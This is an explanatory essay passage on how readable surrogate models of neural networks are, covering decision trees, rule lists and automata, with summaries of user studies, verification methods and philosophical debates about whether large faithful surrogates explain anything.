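A reader who wants to know what a network has learned needs to ask more general questions than how it classifies one example. In the hardest task that Piltaver and colleagues set, respondents had to find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that don't fly. The trees had only 3 to 11 leaves, but accuracy fell to 72.8% (89% for experts and 64% for students). The number of leaves mattered more here than when respondents classified a single animal, because finding the unusual property required scanning most of the tree.

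Respondents did much better when they only had to check whether a tree agreed with a general statement about animals, answering correctly 96.0% of the time and taking 15.9 seconds on average. They were slower and made more mistakes when the statement was negated, and negation had a larger effect than extra depth or leaves. This could be a problem for patched rule lists, because each rule implicitly negates the conditions of every rule above it.

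Bastani and colleagues tested how accurately 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could answer questions about two surrogates of the random forest that predicted diabetes risk. One was a tree with 31 nodes, drawn as a diagram, and the other was a much shorter rule list, laid out like a computer program. The five questions included how the surrogate would classify a particular patient and which patients a programme to help smokers quit should target. The researchers told the students to skip any question they couldn't answer within one or two minutes. The students answered at least as accurately with the tree as with the rule list, and the overall difference in the tree's favour was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

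One question was about patients who take arthritis medication. To answer it from the rule list, students had to recognise that only the first three lines were relevant to these patients, and 65% did. For the tree, 91% answered the corresponding question correctly. To relate the first rule in this list to the sixth, a reader also has to consider the four in between, whereas a tree's branches show which patients each test applies to.

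The students also read two surrogates of the cart-pole controller, a tree with 15 nodes and a decision set. One question was whether the action depended on the cart's position, though in theory it shouldn't. The students were again at least as accurate with the tree, but the difference wasn't significant.

The diabetes result shows that a larger surrogate can be easier to read than a smaller one, but the two also differed in layout, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare displays of the same tree on a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a diagram to plain text by an average of 2.31. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by less, an average of 1.92. Some of the 26-point gap on the arthritis question may therefore come from the rule list's program-like layout.

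A surrogate can also mislead someone who reads it correctly if it doesn't match the original model. Bastani and colleagues checked the answers to four of the diabetes questions against the random forest. All four answers from the tree matched, but only three from the rule list did, so a student who read the rule list perfectly would still have drawn one false conclusion about the forest.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared three formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one entry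 applies to each input. In such a table, no entry can override another to handle an exception, so the patched diabetes model from earlier would need seven entries, one for each leaf of the patched tree.

### Which kinds of size matter

Lage and colleagues ran separate experiments on different ways of making a decision set more complex. In the experiment on length, the sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each extra output term added about two seconds. The effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (meals and medicines).

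Another experiment varied the number of new concepts (combinations of conditions that recur in the rules). Each concept added about six seconds to readers' response time. Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined on its own line than when the combination was written out wherever it occurred. Using the same conditions in more lines had no significant effect.

The comparison between lines and concepts isn't entirely fair, because readers could skip lines that didn't apply but needed every concept to reach the answer. Still, it suggests that a shorter description isn't always quicker to use. Replacing a repeated condition with a named feature shortens the surrogate, but the reader then has to look up the definition.

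None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions to put accuracy before speed, which led people to spend longer on harder questions instead of making more mistakes. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have raised accuracy. With much larger rule sets, time alone could become the obstacle. If each rule continued to add one second, answering a question using ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules for the neutrino data would take about 25 minutes.

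For trees, the number of leaves predicts how hard people think the whole tree is. Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to rate the 11 trees, and the average difficulty had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. They also tried a measure that takes account of how many inputs reach each leaf:

$$c = \sum_{l} \frac{n_l}{n} \sum_{i \in \text{path}(l)} b_i,$$

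where *n*<sub>*l*</sub> of the *n* inputs reach leaf *l*, and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of branches at each node on the way. This measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings. In a tree of yes-or-no questions, it equals twice the average number of questions per input, so a patch deep in the tree for a rare exception barely changes it. The number of leaves rises with every patch. The two measures would therefore give very different accounts of a surrogate that had grown through hundreds of small patches, and ratings of 11 small trees can't settle which is closer to what readers experience. On average, respondents rated even the hardest of these trees as less than "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees.

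Earlier studies don't all find that smaller models or explanations are easier to understand. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and co-authors, in which more complete explanations helped people understand accurately how the system worked. They also cite a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 50 students compared pairs of models, as evidence that larger models are sometimes more interpretable. But Piltaver and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand.

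### Whether readers notice errors

People often read a surrogate to find faults in the network, but those who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its output.

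In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, behind the groups who saw no formula. On ordinary apartments, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complex, hidden one, although they would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's predictions.

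The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices one-tenth as high, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the strange combination of rooms because the formula gave them too much to take in. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't.

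The models in these studies were linear, with at most eight features, rather than trees or automata, but someone looking for one bad branch among hundreds of reasonable ones faces a similar difficulty. The note used in the fourth experiment is also easy to adapt, because a refinement loop produces a list of inputs on which the network contradicted a simpler surrogate. Showing readers that list might direct their attention as the note did.

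Experts can find faults in a surrogate of moderate size without such help. In the 31-node diabetes tree, Bastani and colleagues noticed a branch that classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients with these diagnoses had probably seen a doctor recently, who might have recommended ways to reduce their risk. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visits to a doctor had a higher risk than those with one. The forest was therefore giving a low-risk label to patients who particularly needed preventive care.

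### Tested sizes and extracted sizes

In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) built decision-tree surrogates of a neural network trained on credit-risk data. A tree with 101 nodes had a fidelity of 94.2%, one with 203 nodes reached 97.7%, and one with 325 nodes reached 100%. Their tool for exploring these trees draws each one beside a table of its rules, and users can collapse branches or choose a lower fidelity to get a smaller tree.

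Five people with experience in machine learning tried the tool on this dataset. Two of them spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about how the features affected the model's output, and one spotted many outliers. Di Castro and Bertini call the study preliminary. They didn't score these conclusions or compare trees of different sizes, so the study doesn't show how accurately people read a tree with 325 nodes.

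The table compares the largest sizes that researchers reported in tests with scores with the sizes of some surrogates from earlier sections.

| Format | Largest size in scored tests | Extracted surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 31 nodes | 769 nodes (Atari Pong), 9,757 nodes (half-cheetah) |
| Decision set or other unordered rules | 10 rules | 87 rules (XOR), 1,485 rules (neutrinos) |
| DFA | Not included in these studies | 118 states (counting), 134 states (email), 441 states (JSON lists) |

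The Atari Pong tree is about 25 times as large as the largest tree in the scored tests, and the half-cheetah tree is more than 300 times as large. The neutrino rule set is about 150 times as long as the longest decision set that Lage and colleagues used. Unlike these surrogates, the DFAs came from a loop that patches counterexamples, and their state counts understate how much there is to read. The email DFA has 134 states and 38 symbols, which make 5,092 transitions, though a diagram could merge many of them.

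Some extracted surrogates fall within the tested size range. VIPER's tree for toy Pong has 31 nodes, and TREPAN's trees have at most 15 internal nodes, though their "at least *m* of *n*" splits are more complicated than anything in these tests. Surrogates of this size often achieve most of the available fidelity. The tests don't cover the larger sizes at which hundreds of extra nodes or rules add the last few percentage points of fidelity, so they can't show how much harder a surrogate becomes to read as a result.

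## Whether a large faithful surrogate explains the network

No study so far has shown that people can read a surrogate with hundreds of states or thousands of rules. However faithful it is, a large, irregular surrogate probably explains little to someone who hopes to understand it as a whole. It may still help explain the network to someone with a specific question, because a computer can search a surrogate that no person could read and return a short answer.

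### The sceptical argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a network must be something a person can grasp.
2. A surrogate that matches a complex network on every input must be large.
3. A person can't grasp a model that large.
4. Therefore, a surrogate that matches a complex network on every input doesn't explain it.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) requires an explanation to make sense to the user and accurately reflect the model. A small decision tree meets both requirements, because a reader can understand the whole tree and therefore every prediction it makes. The sceptic denies that any surrogate can meet both for a complex network.

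The demand that a person grasp the whole model goes back to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. No format is therefore readable at every size, and a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

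*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the largest tree that a person of normal cognition can grasp at a depth of 2, with four leaves. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the estimate that people can handle about five to nine items at once. These limits look too low for some purposes, since readers in the experiments answered questions well from a tree with 31 nodes, but a DFA with 441 states is far larger than all of these.

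Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If a separate model matched the original perfectly, it would equal the original, and people could use it instead. This assumes that the perfect copy is readable. A copy too large to read could match the network everywhere and leave people with two models they don't understand. Together, the two arguments leave a choice between a small surrogate that is wrong somewhere and a fully faithful one that is unreadable.

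John Dutton and William Starbuck had already stated this dilemma, known as Bonini's paradox, in 1971. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. The paradox is named after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who published a simulation of a firm in 1963. A popular illustration is Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map drawn on the same scale as the territory.

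The paradox is in one way worse for surrogates than for models of firms. A complete simulation of a firm at least lets managers test decisions without risking the business. But anyone with access to a network can already run it on any input, so a perfect copy predicts nothing new. A copy in a different format can still be useful, because many checks that are routine on a DFA or a tree are much harder on a network.

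### Letting a computer read the surrogate

Model checking automatically tests whether everything a system can do obeys a given rule. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine it with L*. They write the rule as a DFA that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. Each time L* produces a surrogate, the model checker searches for a string that the surrogate accepts and the rule forbids. If it finds one, they run the network on that string. If the network also accepts the string, they have found a real error in the network and stop. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample to the surrogate, and L* uses it to revise the surrogate.

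If the surrogate obeys the rule, they sample random strings to look for any that the network accepts and the surrogate rejects. These also serve as counterexamples. If they find none, they report that the network satisfies the rule.

They tried this on 30 networks and 138 rules, and compared it with random testing and with extracting a DFA first and checking it afterwards:

| Method | Rules for which it found an error | Average time | Average length of the failing string | Average states |
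|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | No DFA |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 319 |
| Check every proposal | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 26 |

Extracting first produced DFAs 12 times as large and found about a quarter as many errors. The smaller DFAs were probably less faithful overall, but they only had to be accurate enough for the search to find a string that broke the rule.

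Random testing found the most errors, but a failing string of 111 symbols reveals little about what went wrong, and a DFA can reveal more. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and the symbols abce formed a loop in the extracted DFA. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found repeatable errors of this kind for 81 of the 109 failing strings.

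In a second experiment, seven networks had learned to recognise chains of contact that could spread an infection. Each person in a chain must have met the next. A DFA with two states was enough to find an error in every network, in 0.4 seconds on average. The failing strings were easy to interpret because each contained only two people, who had never met. Extracting a DFA first took 11 minutes and gave DFAs with an average of 124 states.

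The errors found this way are certain, because the network's output confirms them. A report that the network satisfies a rule is less certain. With the settings in these experiments, it means 99.95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of random strings break the rule, so a rare violation could remain.

Proving that a network obeys a rule doesn't require a faithful surrogate either. A DFA that accepts everything the network accepts and nothing the rule forbids is enough. If the network obeys the rule, the DFA for the rule meets both conditions, however complicated the network's behaviour is. The hard part is proving that the network accepts nothing that this DFA rejects.

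### Asking a tree for rules and changes

*ReasonX* answers questions about decision trees, which its developers note are often too large to understand directly. It turns the path to each leaf into a set of linear constraints, and users add their own. They can fix some features of a person and leave others open, or ask for the smallest change that would give a different output. A solver then finds every path consistent with the request. The answer is also a set of constraints, so users can build their next question on it.

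In one demonstration, two trees trained on different halves of an income dataset stood in for a model before and after retraining. The developers asked what would have to change for both trees to predict an income above $50,000 for a certain person. They found that a capital gain of more than 5,095.5 and at most 5,119 would change the first tree's prediction but not the second's. The trees were only three levels deep, so a patient reader could have found this difference by eye. That would be much harder in trees with hundreds of leaves, but a user could ask the same question about them.

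The answers can also grow with the surrogate. For a model made of boosted trees, increasing the surrogate's depth from 3 to 5 raised its fidelity from 92.1% to 94.8%, but it also raised the average number of rules describing how to reach the other output from 4.3 to 14.4. In 4% of test cases, *ReasonX* gave no answer, which its developers attribute to the surrogate's imperfect fidelity. They haven't yet tested the tool with users.

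### Explaining one decision of an enormous DFA

A person may only want to know why a DFA accepted or rejected one string. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) explains such a decision by looking for a minimal set of positions whose symbols guarantee the output, whatever symbols fill the other positions. Minimal means that removing any position from the set would break the guarantee. The paper also looks for minimal sets of positions where a change could reverse the output.

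In one example, a DFA accepts the string bbbbb. Its path suggests that the first two b's are responsible, because they take it to an accepting state, where it stays. But the third b alone is enough, since the DFA accepts every five-symbol string with a b in the middle. Even a correct trace of a small DFA can therefore suggest a longer explanation than necessary.

These explanations can stay small while the DFA becomes very large. One example is the rule that accepts a string of a's and b's if the *n*th symbol from the end is an a. A DFA reads from left to right, and any symbol could be the last, so its state has to record the last *n* symbols. This takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, which is more than a million for *n* = 20. But the output for any string of at least *n* symbols depends on only one of them, so each explanation contains a single position.

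Finding one explanation takes time proportional to the number of states and the square of the string's length, which is manageable for most extracted DFAs. Listing them all can be much harder because a string can have exponentially many. In the experiments, a string had an average of 50 minimal sets of positions that guaranteed the output, each with about 11 positions, and 255 minimal sets that could reverse it, each with about 15. Cuartas Granada and colleagues measured their method's speed but didn't test whether the explanations meant anything to people. They tested the method on automata for tasks such as solving mazes and detecting malicious network traffic, not on surrogates of neural networks.

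### Whether answers add up to understanding

A reader can have short answers for many strings and still not know the rule. With *n* = 20, the explanation for a string of 30 symbols is position 11, and for a string of 99 symbols it is position 80. The deciding symbol is always 20th from the end, but a reader has to work that out by comparing several answers, and a less regular DFA may have no such pattern.

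Queries also require someone to know what to ask. The researchers could check the contact networks because they knew in advance what a false contact would look like. A rule that every email address must contain an @ would have exposed the fault in the network that accepted 25.net, but someone would have had to think of testing it. A refinement loop needs no such rule, so it can find faults that nobody suspected. A person can then write rules based on those faults and test them on the whole surrogate.

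Whether someone who gets correct answers this way understands the network depends on what understanding means. Speith and colleagues (2024) call the lack of clarity about this a roadblock to progress in the field. A person with a solver can understand a good deal if understanding means being able to find out what the network will do and which parts of the input matter, but may understand almost nothing if it means being able to predict the network unaided.

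If an explanation had to convey the whole mechanism, as the stricter standard requires, people's accounts of their own decisions wouldn't count as explanations. Lipton points out that these accounts can be useful even though they don't reveal how people's brains work.

It is reasonable to require that people can understand an explanation, but they only need to understand the answer they read. That answer can be a failing string of two symbols, even if a computer needed a DFA with hundreds of states to find it. Such answers are enough to check a network against known requirements. Someone who wants a general account of what the network learned still needs a surrogate they can read, or a short description of one that is too large to read.

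### Simplifying on purpose

The sceptic's conclusion applies only to surrogates that match the network on every input, and an explanation may not need to be that faithful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares surrogates to the idealised models that scientists use, which deliberately distort what they describe. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. This is false of every real gas, but the law still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

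Fleisher uses this comparison to answer the objection that surrogates only rationalise a network's behaviour because they work differently from the network. Idealised models also work differently from what they represent, and people still learn from them. On this view, the seven-state DFA for the counting network explains how the network handles ordinary strings, although it leaves out the mistakes on strings such as aca11. Fleisher's talk *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) adds the condition that surrogates play this role "when things go well".

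Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell when a model's falsehoods are acceptable. *SIDEs* contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms and was later removed. Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't explain why the gas law is acceptable and the nitrogen model was not.

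One difference is whether the distortion affects the answer being sought. Ignoring the size of molecules hardly changes the calculated pressure of a thin gas. Cutting off road pollution at 5 km changes the estimate of how much pollution comes from roads, which was what people wanted to know. By the same test, the seven-state DFA is a good idealisation for predicting the network's output on ordinary strings but a bad one for auditing its errors. Sullivan finds that leading methods for ranking features by importance, and for describing what change would alter an output, can fail in the same way.

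A further problem with treating a small surrogate as an idealisation is that someone who extracts a small tree from a network often does not know why the tree works or roughly when it will stop working, whereas physicists know both for the gas law. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) makes the related point that ordinary training does not optimise a network to be easy to simulate. Forcing a simple tree onto the network afterwards therefore relies on strong assumptions that oversimplify its logic.

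The cases that a simplification omits may be the ones that matter most for safety. Suppose a network behaves dangerously on one input in 100,000 and a small surrogate omits this behavior. The surrogate's fidelity can still be 99.999%, but if the network handles a million requests a day, it would behave dangerously about ten times a day. An attacker who knew of such an input could trigger the behavior at will.

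Changing the measure of error doesn't solve this. Rao distinguishes the average error over a distribution of inputs from the worst error on any input, which is more relevant to safety-critical uses. A rare but dangerous error barely changes the average. But if the only outputs are "accept" and "reject", a single counterexample raises the worst error to its maximum, so a surrogate that is wrong on one input in a trillion scores the same as one that is always wrong.

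A safety reviewer needs to know which inputs the surrogate gets wrong, and a refinement loop can find some of them. A pruned surrogate is an idealisation, but if the removed exceptions are listed beside it, the reviewer knows at least some of what it omits. Another option is to require high fidelity only where errors would be dangerous. Rao proves that a surrogate can be much simpler if it has to be accurate only within a limited region rather than for all inputs.

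Rudin would still object that if a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people can't trust the rest without knowing which ones are wrong. Anyone with access to the network can partly address this for an individual decision by running both models on the input and checking whether they agree.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still explain them wrongly. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

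Counterexamples are a good way to catch a surrogate that relies on different features from the original model. If the original model ignores race, it gives the same output for two people who are identical except for race. A surrogate that uses race to give them different outputs must be wrong about at least one of them, and that person is a counterexample. Ordinary test data may contain few such pairs, but a search can construct them. Patching the surrogate on these cases makes it larger, but it can also bring the features it depends on closer to those the original model depends on. When it does, the larger surrogate is a better explanation, even if its fidelity on ordinary data hardly changes.

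### Large surrogates with short descriptions

People can grasp a large model when its parts follow a pattern. A DFA for parentheses nested up to depth 1,000 has 1,002 states, but anyone who understands the one for depth 8 understands this one too, because both count the unclosed parentheses up to a limit. The million-state DFA from the earlier example can be described even more briefly as "the 20th symbol from the end is an a."

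Few of all possible functions have such descriptions. Rao notes that fewer than 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> functions have a description of at most *k* bits, because there are no more programs that short. The full table of a yes-or-no function of 20 input bits has 1,048,576 outputs. At most one such function in 2<sup>48,575</sup> has a description of a million bits or fewer, so almost none of their tables can be shortened by even 5%.

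Trained networks aren't random functions, and the data they learn from often has a simple structure. Training can also push a network towards functions that are easier to describe. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced the tree penalty to do this, and Wu and colleagues later applied it region by region. A faithful surrogate must therefore be large when the network's behaviour has no short description, and researchers have to check whether that is so for each network.

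Readers usually have to find a short description themselves. L* returns states and transitions without identifying that they implement counting, and no algorithm can find the shortest description of every function. Checking a proposed description is much easier than finding one, provided someone can turn it into a DFA of manageable size. For example, a reader who suspects that an extracted DFA handles nesting up to depth 8 can build the 10-state DFA for that rule and have a computer test whether the two accept the same strings.

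A compact form can be harder for a computer to analyze than a larger one. Regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in text, can be exponentially shorter than the equivalent DFAs. But Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that explaining a single output from a regular expression can be PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist, while the same task can be done efficiently on a DFA. It therefore makes sense to keep a short description for people to read and a large DFA for a computer to search.

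A reader can also understand a large model one part at a time. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For instance, a tree node might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret, which rules out surrogates whose inputs are a network's hidden states. It also helps only with questions about a few parts, because someone who understands every node of a tree may still not see what its thousand branches have in common.

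Whether a surrogate becomes harder to understand as it grows therefore depends on what the patches add. In the parentheses extraction, each counterexample increased the depth by one, so a reader could predict the next DFA before seeing it. The counting network, however, accepted blw11 and rejected dnm11 for no apparent reason, and each patch for an error like this gives the reader something new to learn. The sceptic's argument holds for surrogates that grow irregularly like this.

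### Growth as a diagnosis

A surrogate's size may reveal something about the network even when nobody can read the surrogate. When the DFA for the email network reached 134 states, Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "a far more elaborate (and incorrect) function than needed". They describe such cases as "annoyingly frequent", even among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

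The proofs about L* show when this conclusion is safe. Suppose the intended rule needs *N*<sub>0</sub> states, and L* records only the network's real answers. If the network followed the rule exactly, L* could never propose a DFA with more than *N*<sub>0</sub> states. A larger proposal therefore proves that the network breaks the rule on at least one string, even if the loop hasn't finished and nobody has read the DFA. The counting network's rule needs seven states, so an eighth state was enough to prove that the network breaks it.

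However, someone who knows exactly how many states the rule needs probably also knows the rule. They can compare it directly with the proposed DFA, which also shows where the two differ. Size is more useful as a warning when designers have only a rough idea of what the network should learn, for example that ten states should be plenty.

A DFA can be large even when the network has learned its task perfectly, because some simple rules have no small DFA. A network that had learned to check the 20th symbol from the end would yield more than a million states, and one that had learned unlimited nesting would make the loop run forever. The choice of inputs can also make the DFA grow, as it did for the transformer whose surrogate went from 2 states to 53 when the learner included malformed strings.

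With other extraction methods, a surrogate's size may come from the method or the format, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the network. Dividing up a network's hidden states can produce an automaton with thousands of states, even if the network behaves like a five-state DFA. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time keeps growing along a diagonal boundary, although the network may have learned exactly the right rule.

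A surrogate's size is also a poor measure of how often the network is wrong, since a single long exception can add dozens of states. Weiss and colleagues mention a network by Gorman and Sproat that learned to read out numbers from 22 million examples. It made no errors on 2.2 million development examples, but made fewer than 24 on a separate test of 240,000. A DFA that reproduced such errors could be very large even though the network was almost always right. Conversely, a small surrogate doesn't prove that the network is correct, because the network may have learned a simple but wrong rule, or the search for counterexamples may have stopped too early.

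In medicine or criminal justice, there is usually no known rule to compare a network with, but researchers can train a small readable model directly on the data. If it predicts as well as the complex model, whatever makes the complex model's surrogate large isn't improving the complex model's predictions. Rudin reports that three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

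The complex model sometimes predicts better. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with a readable model that adds up one curve for each feature. The black box had a 91.7% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 90.0% for the readable model. Predictors built from explanations of the black box came close to its performance, so people could keep its accuracy and still see much of what the readable model would have shown them. But according to the study, the choice also depends on whether people can audit a decision, contest it or act to change it, which a fidelity score doesn't measure.
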